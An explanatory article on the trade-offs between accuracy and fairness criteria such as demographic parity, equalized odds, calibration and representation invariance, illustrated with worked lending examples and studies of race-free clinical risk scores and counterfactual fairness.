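# The accuracy cost of making classifier scores independent of sensitive attributes

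## What does it mean to remove an attribute from a score?

A classifier is a model that sorts cases into classes, such as loans that borrowers will repay and loans they will not. Most classifiers do this by giving each person a score, usually an estimate of the probability of the outcome. Average scores often differ between men and women or between racial groups, and these differences affect who gets a loan or an early release. One response in algorithmic fairness research is to train the classifier so that its scores have the same distribution in every group. This usually makes the predictions worse, because group membership (the sensitive attribute) tends to correlate with the outcome. How much worse depends on the task, the training method and how researchers measure the decline.

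### A lender and 200 applicants

Suppose a lender scores 100 applicants from each of two groups. The score estimates the probability that an applicant will repay and, for simplicity, takes only three values.

| Score | Group 1: applicants | Group 1: repay | Group 2: applicants | Group 2: repay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 40 | 32 | 20 | 16 |
| 0.6 | 40 | 24 | 20 | 12 |
| 0.2 | 20 | 4 | 60 | 12 |
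| Total | 100 | 60 | 100 | 40 |

The base rate is the share of a group whose recorded outcome is positive. Repayment is the positive outcome here, so the base rate is 60 percent in Group 1 and 40 percent in Group 2. The lender makes each decision by comparing the score with a threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, it approves everyone who scores 0.8 or 0.6, or 80 people in Group 1 and 40 in Group 2.

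Accuracy is the share of decisions that match the outcome. The lender is right about 84 approved applicants who repay and 64 refused applicants who would have defaulted, so its accuracy is 148 out of 200, or 74 percent. (A real lender never learns what the people it turned away would have done. The example grants it that knowledge.)

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not require a threshold. If we pick one of the 100 repayers and one of the 100 defaulters at random, AUROC is the chance that the repayer has the higher score, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The lender's score has an AUROC of 0.776.

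### Three criteria

Demographic parity holds when every group receives positive decisions at the same rate. The lender approves 80 percent of Group 1 and 40 percent of Group 2, a demographic parity gap of 40 percentage points. It could close the gap by approving 40 people in each group, requiring a score of at least 0.8 in Group 1 but only 0.6 in Group 2. Accuracy would then drop to 70 percent. This is the highest accuracy possible with equal approval rates and these scores, because each additional approval in Group 1 would require approving someone in Group 2 who scores 0.2, and four in five people with that score default. Score independence is stricter than demographic parity because it requires the distribution of scores to be the same in every group, which makes approval rates equal at any common threshold.

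Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, objected that demographic parity does not restrict who gets approved within a group. The lender could approve the best 40 applicants from Group 2 and choose 40 from Group 1 at random. The approval rates would match, but 28 of the approved applicants in Group 2 would repay and only about 24 of those in Group 1.

Their own proposal, equalized odds, requires every group to have the same true positive rate (here, the share of repayers the lender approves) and the same false positive rate (the share of defaulters it approves). At the threshold of 0.5, the lender approves 56 of the 60 repayers in Group 1 but only 28 of the 40 in Group 2. It approves 24 of the 40 defaulters in Group 1 and 12 of the 60 in Group 2. Hardt and colleagues showed how to repair an existing score after training by using separate thresholds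 for the groups and, where thresholds alone are not enough, a lottery. One repair for this lender is to approve everyone in Group 1 who scores 0.8 and a random two thirds of those who score 0.6. In Group 2, the lender would approve everyone who scores above 0.2 and a random third of the rest. Accuracy falls to 67 percent, which is the highest accuracy that any repair can reach from these scores while achieving equalized odds.

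A score is calibrated by group when, in each group, a fraction *p* of the people who score *p* have the outcome. The lender's score already has this property. Of the applicants who score 0.8, 32 of 40 repay in Group 1 and 16 of 20 in Group 2, which is 80 percent in each group. Repayment rates also match the scores in the other two rows of the table. Models trained only for accuracy are often close to calibrated by group.

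| Decision rule | Approved (Group 1 / 2) | True positive rate | False positive rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold of 0.5 for everyone | 80% / 40% | 93% / 70% | 60% / 20% | 74% |
| Demographic parity | 40% / 40% | 53% / 70% | 20% / 20% | 70% |
| Equalized odds | 67% / 60% | 80% / 80% | 47% / 47% | 67% |

### Why the lender cannot have all three

Neither repair satisfies both demographic parity and equalized odds, and no other useful repair could. A group's approval rate is its base rate times the true positive rate, plus its share of defaulters times the false positive rate. If both groups have the same true and false positive rates, their approval rates differ by the gap in base rates (0.2) times the difference between the true and false positive rates. That product is zero only if the lender approves repayers and defaulters equally often, in which case its decisions carry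 no information about repayment.

Calibration also conflicts with score independence when the groups have different base rates. Calibrated scores average to each group's base rate, here 0.6 in one group and 0.4 in the other, but independent scores have the same distribution in both groups and so the same average.

The conflict between calibration and equalized odds takes a little more work. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved that a score can combine calibration by group with equal average scores for each outcome class only if base rates are equal or prediction is perfect. The lender's numbers are enough to follow the proof. Let *x* be the average score of a defaulter and *y* the average score of a repayer, and suppose that each is the same in both groups. Under calibration, the scores in a group add up to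 its number of repayers:

- Group 1: 40*x* + 60*y* = 60
- Group 2: 60*x* + 40*y* = 40

The only solution is *x* = 0 and *y* = 1, so every defaulter scores 0 and every repayer scores 1. The theorem applies to any score with equalized odds, because such a score has equal class averages.

For yes-or-no decisions, Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, derived a matching identity. Write *p* for the base rate and PPV for the positive predictive value, which here is the share of approved applicants who repay. Then

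false positive rate = *p* / (1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × true positive rate.

At the 0.5 threshold, PPV is 70 percent in both of the lender's groups. Since *p* differs between the groups, at least one of the two error rates must differ too.

Perfect prediction is an exception to the impossibility results of Kleinberg and Chouldechova, but it does not ensure demographic parity. A lender with perfect foresight would still approve 60 people in Group 1 and 40 in Group 2. *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (Parikh, Petersen and colleagues, 2026) extends these conflicts from scores to the internal features a model uses to compute them. A developer who faces unequal base rates therefore has to choose a criterion, and the mathematics does not determine which one to choose.

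### Deleting the attribute and making the score independent of it

"Removing" an attribute can refer to the inputs of a model or to its output.

The lender can delete the attribute from the model's inputs by dropping the column that records group membership and training on income, debts and employment history. The scores in the table may already come from such a model. If applicants in Group 2 have lower incomes, a model can produce exactly these scores without seeing group membership, and the approval rates stay at 80 and 40 percent. Hardt and colleagues rejected this approach, known as "fairness through unawareness", as ineffective because other features often let a model predict the missing attribute.

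Independence requires that a classifier's output reveal nothing about an applicant's group. The lender's score falls far short of this. Of the 60 people who score 0.8, 40 belong to Group 1, and of the 80 who score 0.2, 60 belong to Group 2. A crude way to get independence is to replace each score with the applicant's rank within their own group, breaking ties by lot. Both groups then contain every rank from 1 to 100 exactly once. If the lender approves the top 40 ranks, its accuracy is 70 percent, the same as under demographic parity. But a given rank no longer implies the same chance of repayment in both groups. Among applicants ranked 21 to 40, about 80 percent repay in Group 1 and about 60 percent in Group 2.

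Ranking within groups requires the attribute column that deletion removes. More refined methods can work without the attribute once the model is in use, but they generally need it during training. A policy that bars developers from using data on race or sex can therefore make it harder to build a score that is independent of those attributes.

### Why accuracy and AUROC can disagree about the cost

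Researchers usually report the performance lost to independence relative to an unconstrained model, which is the same model trained only for accuracy. Some report the loss in accuracy and others in AUROC, and the two figures are not interchangeable.

If the lender merges the scores 0.8 and 0.6 into 0.7, no decision changes and accuracy stays at 74 percent. But AUROC falls from 0.776 to 0.740 because the score no longer separates the better applicants from the merely acceptable ones. If the lender instead subtracts 0.2 from every score, the ranking and AUROC stay the same, but applicants who used to score 0.6 drop below the threshold and accuracy falls to 68 percent. The lender could restore the lost accuracy by lowering the threshold by the same amount. Some of the apparent loss of accuracy may therefore come from not adjusting the threshold after the scores change.

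Accuracy also depends on how common the outcome is. Across both groups, the lender approves 84 percent of repayers and 36 percent of defaulters. If only one applicant in ten repaid, and the score distributions for repayers and defaulters stayed the same, AUROC would not change, but accuracy would be 66 percent. The lender could reach 90 percent by refusing everybody, which would also satisfy demographic parity exactly. On a task with a rare outcome, a method can therefore ruin a score's ability to separate the two outcomes while accuracy falls only slightly.

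### Three data sets that recur

The *Adult* data set (UCI Machine Learning Repository, 1996) holds 1994 US census records on 48,842 people, including their sex and race. The task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (Fabris, Messina and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 558 fairness articles from 2014 to mid-2021 and found Adult in 118, more than any other data set.

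Small accuracy losses on the Adult dataset are weak evidence of small losses elsewhere. About 76 percent of the people in it earn $50,000 or less, so a model that predicts this for everyone is right 76 percent of the time. *Retiring Adult* (Ding, Hardt and colleagues, 2021) reports 85 percent accuracy for an ordinary logistic regression, only nine points better. The $50,000 cutoff is at the 89th percentile of women's incomes, and the same regression is 92.7 percent accurate on women largely because so few of them earn more than that. When Ding and colleagues rebuilt the data with other cutoffs, demographic parity reduced accuracy significantly more near $25,000 than near $50,000.

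The Broward County data come from ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, an investigation of a commercial risk score that the Florida county used in pretrial release decisions. The main file covers 7,214 defendants and records whether each was arrested again within two years. ProPublica correctly objected that the score wrongly flagged 45 percent of Black defendants who were not re-arrested, compared with 23 percent of white ones. Defenders of COMPAS answered, also correctly, that the score was calibrated. Chouldechova found re-arrest rates of 51 percent for Black defendants and 39 percent for white defendants, so her identity applies to them as it does to the lender's two groups.

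Two flaws in these data affect any loss of accuracy measured on them. First, they record arrests rather than crimes, and Chouldechova and Roth (2018), in *The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning*, note that arrest records probably overstate offending in groups that the police watch more closely. Second, Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that ProPublica had mistakenly kept 998 re-arrested defendants whose follow-up was too short. Without them, the two-year re-arrest rate falls from 45.1 to 36.2 percent. Predicting "no re-arrest" for everyone is then right 64 percent of the time instead of 55, while the accuracy of COMPAS stays at roughly 65 percent. The published file therefore exaggerates how much prediction improves on this baseline, which leaves a debiasing method more accuracy to lose.

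*CheXpert* (Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues, 2019) introduced a benchmark of 224,316 chest X-rays from 65,240 patients at Stanford Hospital. A program used the radiologists' reports to label each examination for 14 observations, such as an enlarged heart or fluid in the lungs. Many of these are uncommon. Only 2.4 percent of the training examinations have a positive label for pneumonia, so a model that never reported it would be right about 98 percent of the time if uncertain labels counted as negative. Irvin and colleagues compared their models by AUROC, on which such a model would score 0.5.

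## What does deleting the attribute from the inputs do?

Deleting the attribute, known as fairness through unawareness, guarantees that two applicants who match on every remaining input get the same score, whatever their group. EU anti-discrimination law prohibits the use of protected attributes in several kinds of decision (Ghili, Kazemi and Karbasi, 2018, *Eliminating Latent Discrimination*). However, because groups usually differ on the remaining inputs too, deletion tends to reduce accuracy only slightly and to leave much of the gap between groups in place.

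### How the other inputs take over

Suppose a lender knows only two things about each applicant: their group and whether they own a home.

| Applicants | Number | Repay | Score with group | Score without group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1, owners | 80 | 52 | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| Group 1, renters | 20 | 11 | 0.55 | 0.39 |
| Group 2, owners | 20 | 9 | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| Group 2, renters | 80 | 28 | 0.35 | 0.39 |

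A linear regression on both inputs reproduces the repayment rates exactly:

score = 0.35 + 0.10 × owner + 0.20 × Group 1

Here "owner" is 1 for owners and 0 for renters, and "Group 1" is 1 for its members and 0 for everyone else. If the lender deletes the group column and refits the regression, the result is 0.39 + 0.22 × owner. The weight on home ownership more than doubles because 80 percent of owners belong to Group 1 but only 20 percent of renters do.

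Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias. Let *β* be an input's weight when the regression includes the attribute, *γ* the attribute's own weight, and *δ* the slope from regressing the attribute on the input. Without the attribute, the input's weight becomes

*β* + *γδ*.

This follows from writing the attribute as a constant plus *δ* times the input plus a remainder uncorrelated with the input, and substituting that into the full regression. In the example, *δ* is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, so the input's coefficient becomes 0.10 + 0.20 × 0.6 = 0.22. The extra term, here 0.20 × 0.6, is zero only if the attribute adds nothing to the prediction or is uncorrelated with the input.

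With a threshold of 0.5, the full model approves everyone in Group 1 and nobody in Group 2, and its accuracy is 63 percent. After deletion, the lender approves all owners, who make up 80 percent of Group 1 and 20 percent of Group 2, and accuracy falls to 61 percent. The score is also no longer calibrated within each group. Every owner now scores 0.61, but 65 percent of owners in Group 1 repay and only 45 percent of those in Group 2. Deletion pulls the two groups' estimates toward each other, so when the outcome is a disease, it understates risk in the group that has more of it.

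On real data, deleting the attribute can leave the demographic parity gap almost unchanged. Boedi and Grabner (2021), in *Learning to Ignore*, trained a neural network on the Adult census data with and without the column for sex. Accuracy was 85 percent both times, and the gap was 16 percentage points with the column and 17 without it.

### Train with the attribute, then mask it

Ghili and colleagues proposed a repair that uses the attribute in training but not in the final decision. They were concerned that distorted weights could change how people rank within a group. Suppose test scores and extracurricular activities both predict college admission, and test scores are more strongly correlated with group membership. A model without the attribute may shift weight from one predictor to the other to compensate. Two applicants from the same group can then swap ranks, even though their group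 has no bearing on which of them is stronger.

The repair, "train-then-mask", has three steps. First, the developer trains the model on all inputs, including the attribute, so that the other weights aren't distorted. When scoring people, the developer enters the same attribute value for everyone. Finally, the developer adds a constant to every score, chosen to maximize accuracy on held-out data.

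In the home-ownership example, treating everyone as a member of Group 2 gives owners 0.45 and renters 0.35, and adding 0.10 moves them to 0.55 and 0.45. The difference in average score between the groups is 0.26 in the full model, 0.13 after deletion and 0.06 after masking, but the lender still approves exactly the owners. With a single remaining input, masking has no ranking to correct, so it can improve on deletion only when the model has to weight several inputs against each other.

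Ghili and colleagues compared the options on the Adult dataset using a linear support vector machine. The unconstrained model had an accuracy of 82.5 percent, and its rate of positive predictions was 17.0 points higher for men than for women. Deleting sex gave an accuracy of 82.4 percent and a gap of 16.3 points, and masking gave 82.3 percent and 9.2 points. Masking narrowed the gap mostly by lowering the rate for men, from 24.8 to 18.8 percent, while the rate for women rose from 7.8 to 9.6 percent.

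The proof that masking gives the most accurate classifier of its kind assumes that the attribute does not change how the other inputs rank people. Linear models without interaction terms meet this condition, but neural networks may not. Like deletion, masking also generally loses calibration by group.

### Kidney function

Medicine has the most informative evidence on deletion, because hospitals have taken race out of scores they use. Doctors estimate how much fluid a patient's kidneys filter per minute from the blood level of creatinine, a waste product. A widely used equation from 2009 multiplied the result by 1.159 for Black patients. Critics feared that the higher estimates would move Black patients down the queue for transplants. In 2021, a working group of two US kidney organizations recommended a version refitted without race.

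The developers had tried two ways of removing race. In the first, they dropped the multiplier and kept the rest of the equation, which treats everyone as non-Black and is the same as masking without the final constant. In the second, they refit the equation without race, which is deletion in the strict sense. They tested both on 4,050 people with directly measured filtration rates. The table gives the median error in milliliters per minute, adjusted for body size. A plus sign means the equation overestimated kidney function.

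| Equation | Black participants | Other participants |
|---|---|---|
| Creatinine, with race | +3.7 | +0.5 |
| Creatinine, multiplier dropped | −7.1 | +0.5 |
| Creatinine, refitted without race | −3.6 | +3.9 |
| Creatinine and cystatin C, refitted without race | −0.1 | +2.9 |

Refitting left the difference in error between the groups at 7.6 and only divided the error between them. The usual measure of accuracy, the share of estimates within 30 percent of the measured value, changed little, rising from 85 to 87 percent for Black participants and falling from 89.5 to 86.5 percent for the others. The effect on diagnosis is larger than one would expect from those figures. Applied to the US adult population, the refitted equation raises the estimated prevalence of chronic kidney disease among Black adults from 14.3 to 16.3 percent and lowers it among other adults from 11.7 to 10.3 percent.

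Using cystatin C, a second blood marker, improved accuracy more than either including or omitting race. Yan, Williams and colleagues (2024), in *Bias and Accuracy of Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimating Equations in the US*, pooled 12 studies with 44,721 patients and found that equations using cystatin C alone had an average error of less than one unit in both groups. For Black participants, the errors of creatinine equations ranged from an overestimate of 9.0 to an underestimate of 12.3, although the latter figure comes from only 37 prospective kidney donors. *Test accuracy of glomerular filtration rate estimation with creatinine and cystatin C*, which studied an English cohort with moderate kidney disease, reports no significant loss of accuracy for Black patients when the ethnicity factor was removed. However, the 2021 creatinine equation was still less accurate for them than for white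 patients.

### Cancer scores

Deleting race from a cancer risk model can leave its AUROC nearly unchanged while making its predictions much less accurate for one group. Kerlikowske, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of race and ethnicity on advanced breast cancer risk prediction*, used data on 931,186 women aged 40 to 74 to test removing race and ethnicity from a model that guides how often women have mammograms and whether they should consider additional imaging. AUROC fell only from 0.682 to 0.677. But among Black women screened annually, the new model predicted 61 advanced cancers for every 100 that occurred, whereas the original had predicted the right number. Among Black women who developed advanced cancer, the share classified as intermediate or high risk fell from 75.3 to 47.5 percent.

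AUROC doesn't reflect this because deletion lowers Black women's scores by roughly the same amount, so their ranking among themselves hardly changes. The AUROC among Black women rose slightly, from 0.653 to 0.656. Deletion worsens only the ranking of Black women relative to other women, and Black women accounted for 9 percent of the annual screenings.

An argument for deletion is that it lowered the share of all Black women rated at intermediate or high risk from 58.5 percent to 24.1 percent. Most women in those categories never develop advanced cancer, and closer screening exposes them to false alarms and unnecessary biopsies.

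Deleting the attribute can also make predictions worse when an input predicts the outcome differently in different groups. Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024), in *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities*, studied colorectal cancer in 77,836 adults from the southeastern United States. A recorded family history of the disease multiplied the odds of cancer by 1.74 for white participants but made no difference for Black participants, probably because their family histories were less completely recorded. A model without race has to give family history the same weight for everyone, so it lowers Black patients' predicted risk too much when no family history is recorded. Black participants made up 69 percent of the sample and had the higher cancer rate, but they were only 66.1 percent of the people in the top half of predicted risk. Including race in the model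 raised that share to 74.4 percent. AUROC again changed little, from 0.606 without race to 0.613 with it. Masking would not solve this problem, because the correct weight for family history depends on race.

*Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence* (Khor, Haupt and colleagues, 2023) gives mixed evidence for its conclusion that omitting race may harm minority patients. Among 4,230 patients followed after surgery, AUROC was 0.75 with or without race. Omitting race raised the share of recurrences missed at a 5 percent risk threshold from 9.2 to 12.0 percent among Hispanic patients and from 1.6 to 10.0 percent among Asian patients. It also worsened calibration for Black patients. But the model without race ranked Black patients' risk slightly more accurately, with an AUROC of 0.79 instead of 0.76, and had a slightly higher estimated clinical benefit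 for them. The study included only 554 Black patients, so its results for them are uncertain.

### How many decisions change

A badly calibrated score does harm only if it changes someone's decision. Coots, Saghafian and colleagues (2023) examined this in *Reevaluating the Role of Race and Ethnicity in Diabetes Screening*, using data from about 18,000 participants in a US national health survey. They first predicted diabetes from age and body mass index alone. Among Asian participants with a predicted risk of 1 percent, about 2 percent had diabetes. Adding waist size, family history, income and several other inputs did not fix the error, so a developer cannot count on finding a substitute as good as cystatin C.

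Even so, 84 percent of Asian, 93 percent of white, 96 percent of Hispanic and 97 percent of Black participants would get the same screening recommendation with or without race. The people whose recommendation changes also have little at stake, because their risk is near the threshold of roughly 1.5 percent above which guidelines suggest screening, and that is about where costs and benefits balance. Coots and colleagues valued detecting a case at 70 times the cost of a screening. If a screening costs $100, it brings an Asian patient with a true risk of 2 percent an average benefit of $140, so a model that wrongly advises against it costs that patient $40. Averaged over the population, including race was worth about $1.50 per person.

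The same team extended the argument to three other diseases in *A Framework for Considering the Value of Race and Ethnicity* (Coots, Saghafian and colleagues, 2025). They found that removing race left recommendations about statins for heart disease unchanged for 98 percent of people, compared with 97 percent for preventive breast cancer drugs and 95 percent for lung cancer scans. For heart disease, including race added the equivalent of two successful interventions per 10,000 people to the 388 that the model without race already provided.

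These estimates assume that the models with race are accurate. If doctors diagnose a disease more readily in one group, a model that includes race may learn that bias and do worse than one that omits it. Coots and colleagues also produced their race-free scores by averaging the original predictions over race instead of fitting new models with better inputs. Their heart-disease results are therefore only a rough guide to PREVENT, a set of race-free equations that the American Heart Association had recently released. Even so, new heart-disease guidelines no longer rely on race, a change that an internist welcomed in Undark's *Medicine’s Move Toward Race-Neutral Risk Assessments* (2026).

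The reassuring result depends on the threshold. If only the quarter of people at highest risk could get statins, the value of including race would rise to about 80 per 10,000 for Black patients, because people near the new cutoff would gain much more from treatment. The breast cancer model also casts doubt on the reassuring view. Its cutoff for intermediate risk is the 75th percentile of predicted risk, about 0.38 percent over six years. Among Black women who did not develop advanced cancer, the median prediction was 0.44 percent with race and 0.27 percent without it. Deleting race therefore moved the median below the cutoff, and the share of Black women above the cutoff fell by 34 percentage points. That drop is harmless only if the benefits and harms of closer screening nearly balance for the women affected.

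### Credit, and the differences that remain

The German Credit data set describes 1,000 people as good or bad credit risks. Ghili and colleagues treated age as the sensitive attribute, which is modestly correlated with length of employment, housing and having a telephone. Deleting age lowered accuracy from 75 to 73 percent and the gap in approval rates between younger and older applicants from 26 to 23 points. Masking gave 74 percent accuracy and a 19-point gap. In a data set this small, a difference of one or two points in accuracy could easily be noise, but the gap clearly remained. Deletion narrowed the gap more on the Broward County re-arrest data, from 35 to 22 points between Black and white defendants, and lowered accuracy only from 76.8 to 76.5 percent.

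None of these models came close to score independence. After Kerlikowske and colleagues removed race, their model still placed 24.1 percent of Black women, 18.9 percent of white women and 10.2 percent of Asian women at intermediate or high risk. In the home-ownership example, once the group column is gone, any score that separates owners from renters gives one value to 80 percent of Group 1 and 20 percent of Group 2. To equalize the two distributions, the lender would have to give everyone the same score. Developers who want a score that is both informative and independent generally have to use the attribute, either in training or to transform the other inputs first, as the statisticians James Johndrow and Kristian Lum did for re-arrest prediction.

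## Is an invariant score an alternative to demographic parity?

Researchers use "invariant" for several requirements. The most common is that a model's internal features be independent of the sensitive attribute. Any score computed from such features satisfies demographic parity, so this requirement is a stricter form of demographic parity, not an alternative to it. Three other kinds of invariance are alternatives, because they can allow approval rates to differ when base rates differ.

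### From one threshold to every threshold

A neural network usually computes a score in two stages. It turns a person's data into a set of internal features, the representation *Z*, and a final layer turns *Z* into the score *S*. The lender approves everyone whose score exceeds a threshold *t*. If *A* is the sensitive attribute, we can write three requirements in order of strictness:

- Demographic parity at the threshold *t*: P(*S* > *t* | *A* = 0) = P(*S* > *t* | *A* = 1)
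- Score independence: P(*S* > *t* | *A* = 0) = P(*S* > *t* | *A* = 1) for every *t*, or *S* ⊥ *A* for short
- Representation invariance: P(*Z* ∈ *B* | *A* = 0) = P(*Z* ∈ *B* | *A* = 1) for every set *B* of representations, or *Z* ⊥ *A*

Each requirement implies the one above it:

1. Let *B* be the set of representations to which the final layer gives a score above *t*. If *Z* ⊥ *A*, this set is equally probable in both groups whatever *t* is, so *S* ⊥ *A*.
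2. If approval rates match at every threshold, they match at the one the lender uses.

Parikh and colleagues give this argument as their first proposition. It assumes only that the final layer and the threshold do not use the attribute.

Demographic parity at one threshold doesn't guarantee score independence. Suppose the four people in one group score 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and the four in another score 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.65. With a threshold of 0.5, the lender approves two people from each group. With a threshold of 0.7, it approves one person from the first group and nobody from the second. Score independence doesn't guarantee representation invariance either. A representation could consist of an applicant's sex and their rank within their own group. If the final layer uses only the rank, the score is independent of sex even though the representation includes it.

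Organizations often adjust the threshold after training, so it matters whether demographic parity holds at one threshold or at all of them. *Wasserstein Fair Classification* (Jiang, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2019) named score independence "strong demographic parity" for this reason. *Towards Threshold Invariant Fair Classification* (Chen and Wu, 2020) called the same property "threshold invariant demographic parity". *Repairing Regressors for Fair Binary Classification at Any Decision Threshold* (Kwegyir-Aggrey, Cooper and colleagues, 2022) treated it as one case of "distributional parity", which the paper also applied to true and false positive rates.

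Jiang and colleagues measure departures from score independence by averaging the demographic parity gap over all thresholds between 0 and 1. The average is 8.75 percentage points in the eight-person example, although the gap at a threshold of 0.5 is zero, and 20 points for the lender with 200 applicants. It also equals the average share of one group's decisions that would change if we moved that group's scores onto the other's. In the small example, we would raise the second group's scores from 0.1 to 0.2, 0.3 to 0.4 and 0.65 to 0.8. A person's decision changes only if the threshold lies between their old and new scores, and for a randomly chosen threshold this happens to 8.75 percent of the second group on average.

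The average gap can be small even when the gap at one threshold is large. Chen and Wu therefore proved that if the two groups' score densities never differ by more than *ε*, the gap is at most *ε*/2 at any threshold.

Some developers only equalize average scores, which Charpentier, Hu and Ratz (2023) call weak demographic parity in *Mitigating Discrimination in Insurance with Wasserstein Barycenters*. In their motor insurance data, the average chance of a claim was 8.94 percent for men and 8.20 percent for women. An insurer could bring both averages to 8.67 percent by raising every woman's estimate by 5.8 percent and lowering every man's by 3 percent. But the two distributions could still have different shapes, so the shares of men and women above a given threshold could still differ.

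Applying the invariance requirement to scores or representations instead of decisions doesn't answer the objection that Hardt and colleagues raised against demographic parity. If the lender ranks Group 2 by expected repayment and Group 1 by lottery, a representation containing only the rank is perfectly invariant, but the lender still picks applicants from Group 1 at random.

### Invariance among people with the same outcome

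Class-conditional invariance compares repayers only with repayers and defaulters only with defaulters. If *Y* is the outcome, it requires

P(*Z* ∈ *B* | *A* = 0, *Y* = *y*) = P(*Z* ∈ *B* | *A* = 1, *Y* = *y*)

for every set *B* and both values of *y*. Applying the earlier proof separately to repayers and defaulters shows that each outcome class has the same score distribution in both groups. True and false positive rates therefore match at every threshold, which is equalized odds. This is the third proposition of Parikh and colleagues.

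When base rates differ between groups, class-conditional invariance lets approval rates differ too, and a more informative score can widen the gap. Class-conditional invariance also allows perfect prediction, since a representation that contains only the true outcome satisfies it, but that representation violates representation invariance whenever base rates differ.

Class-conditional invariance is also more robust to changes in base rates. Suppose a recession cuts the repayment rate in Group 2 from 40 to 20 percent, but the applications of repayers and of defaulters look the same as before. Under the lender's equalized-odds rule, the true and false positive rates stay at 80 and 47 percent in both groups. The lender's demographic parity rule still approves 40 percent of Group 1 but now only 30 percent of Group 2. Parikh and colleagues proved the general result for representations.

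Class-conditional invariance can hide important differences between people with the same recorded outcome. Suppose two groups of patients have the same disease, but one group tends to be more severely ill. Invariance forces the features of both groups to have the same distribution, so the same features can indicate severe illness in one group and mild illness in the other.

### The same link from representation to outcome

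In 2019, Martin Arjovsky and colleagues proposed invariant risk minimization for models trained on data from several environments, such as different hospitals. According to the definition in *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (2020), a representation meets the requirement if a single classifier built on it has the lowest possible loss in every environment. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) writes the training problem in this form:

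minimize the sum of *L*ₑ(*w* ∘ *φ*) over all environments *e*, where *w* must minimize *L*ₑ(*w* ∘ *φ*) in each environment

Here *φ* computes the representation, *w* is the classifier and *L*ₑ is the average loss in environment *e*.

For fairness, we can treat each group as an environment. Under squared error, the best score for a person with representation *z* is the outcome rate among members of their group with that representation. A sufficiently flexible classifier can therefore be optimal for both groups only if

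P(*Y* = 1 | *Z* = *z*, *A* = 0) = P(*Y* = 1 | *Z* = *z*, *A* = 1)

for every *z* that occurs in both. The resulting score is calibrated by group.

This condition doesn't limit differences in approval rates, and the original lender's score satisfies it despite the 40-point gap. Deleting the attribute can violate the condition, as it did in the home-ownership example, where the shared score for owners was too low for Group 1 and too high for Group 2. Restoring the group column fixes this. Invariant prediction therefore allows a representation to contain the attribute, whereas representation invariance requires removing every trace of it.

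### Which criteria conflict when base rates differ

Parikh and colleagues combined their propositions with known results about scores to show which fairness criteria each kind of representation invariance excludes. In stating the result, they assume that the score depends on the attribute, but representation invariance makes that impossible. The table instead gives the conditions that the proofs need.

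| Requirement | Guarantees | Rules out | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representation invariance | Score independence | Calibration by group | Base rates differ |
| Representation invariance | Score independence | Equalized odds | Base rates differ, there are two outcomes, and the score is informative about them |
| Class-conditional invariance | Equalized odds | Score independence | Base rates differ, there are two outcomes, and the score is informative about them |
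| Class-conditional invariance | Equalized odds | Calibration by group | Base rates differ, and every combination of group, score and outcome can occur |

The last condition excludes perfect prediction, which satisfies both equalized odds and calibration by group. Invariant prediction leads to the same conflicts because its score is calibrated by group.

Score independence conflicts even with a weaker form of calibration, in which a score of 0.6 need not mean a 60 percent chance of repayment but must mean the same chance in both groups. If the groups also have the same score distribution, averaging the chance of repayment over the scores gives them the same base rate, which contradicts the assumption that their base rates differ.

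Representation invariance is sometimes compatible with equalized odds when there are more than two outcomes, contrary to another claim by Parikh and colleagues. For example, if borrowers can pay on time, pay late or default, two groups might default equally often while one has more late payers. A score that takes one value for defaulters and another for everyone else has the same distribution in both groups. Its distribution is also the same in both groups within each outcome class, so it satisfies both invariance and equalized odds.

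These results concern entire score distributions, but a developer may only need fair decisions at one threshold. Parikh and colleagues acknowledge that a calibrated score can sometimes produce equal error rates at a particular threshold. Either kind of representation invariance is therefore sufficient but not necessary for the matching decision criterion.

### Counterfactual fairness

Deleting the attribute ensures that a score would not change if we changed the attribute and held the other inputs fixed. But if someone had belonged to another group, their income or education might also have been different. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, proposed a criterion that includes these further changes:

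P(*S*(*A* ← *a*) = *s* | *X* = *x*, *A* = *a*) = P(*S*(*A* ← *a*′) = *s* | *X* = *x*, *A* = *a*)

Here *X* stands for the other inputs, and *S*(*A* ← *a*′) is the score the same person would have received with the attribute value *a*′.

Calculating this score requires a causal model, a set of equations for how the attribute and unobserved background factors *U* produce the other inputs. Suppose a person's income in thousands of dollars is 30 + 10*A* + *U*. An applicant with *A* = 1 earns 45, so *U* must be 5. If we change *A* to 0 and keep *U* fixed, income becomes 35. This would change a score based on income alone but not one based on *U* alone. More generally, a score is counterfactually fair if it depends only on factors that the attribute does not affect.

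Computing *U* from income requires knowing *A*, so counterfactual fairness may require using the attribute. Kusner and colleagues give the example of an insurer predicting accidents. Aggressive drivers prefer red cars and have more accidents. Members of one racial group also prefer red cars but do not drive more aggressively. If the insurer leaves out race and charges more for red cars, it overcharges that group. A linear model that includes both race and car color lets the insurer isolate aggressiveness and charge only for that.

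In this example, the groups have equal accident rates, but when the attribute affects the outcome, counterfactual fairness can forbid even perfect prediction. If prejudiced employers reject members of one group, more people in that group may default on loans because they are out of work. A lender that predicted every default correctly would treat some people differently than if they had belonged to the other group. Equalized odds would permit this lender's decisions. Whether a fair lender should ignore the effect of prejudice on repayment is a moral question. Variants of counterfactual fairness let developers block some causal paths and leave others open.

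Kusner and colleagues tested the idea on a survey of 21,790 US law students. They predicted first-year grades from college grades and entrance exam results, assuming that race and sex influenced all three. The unconstrained model had a root-mean-square error of 0.873, and deleting race and sex raised it to 0.894. Two counterfactually fair models had errors of 0.918 and 0.929. The more accurate of them used only the part of each student's results that race and sex did not predict.

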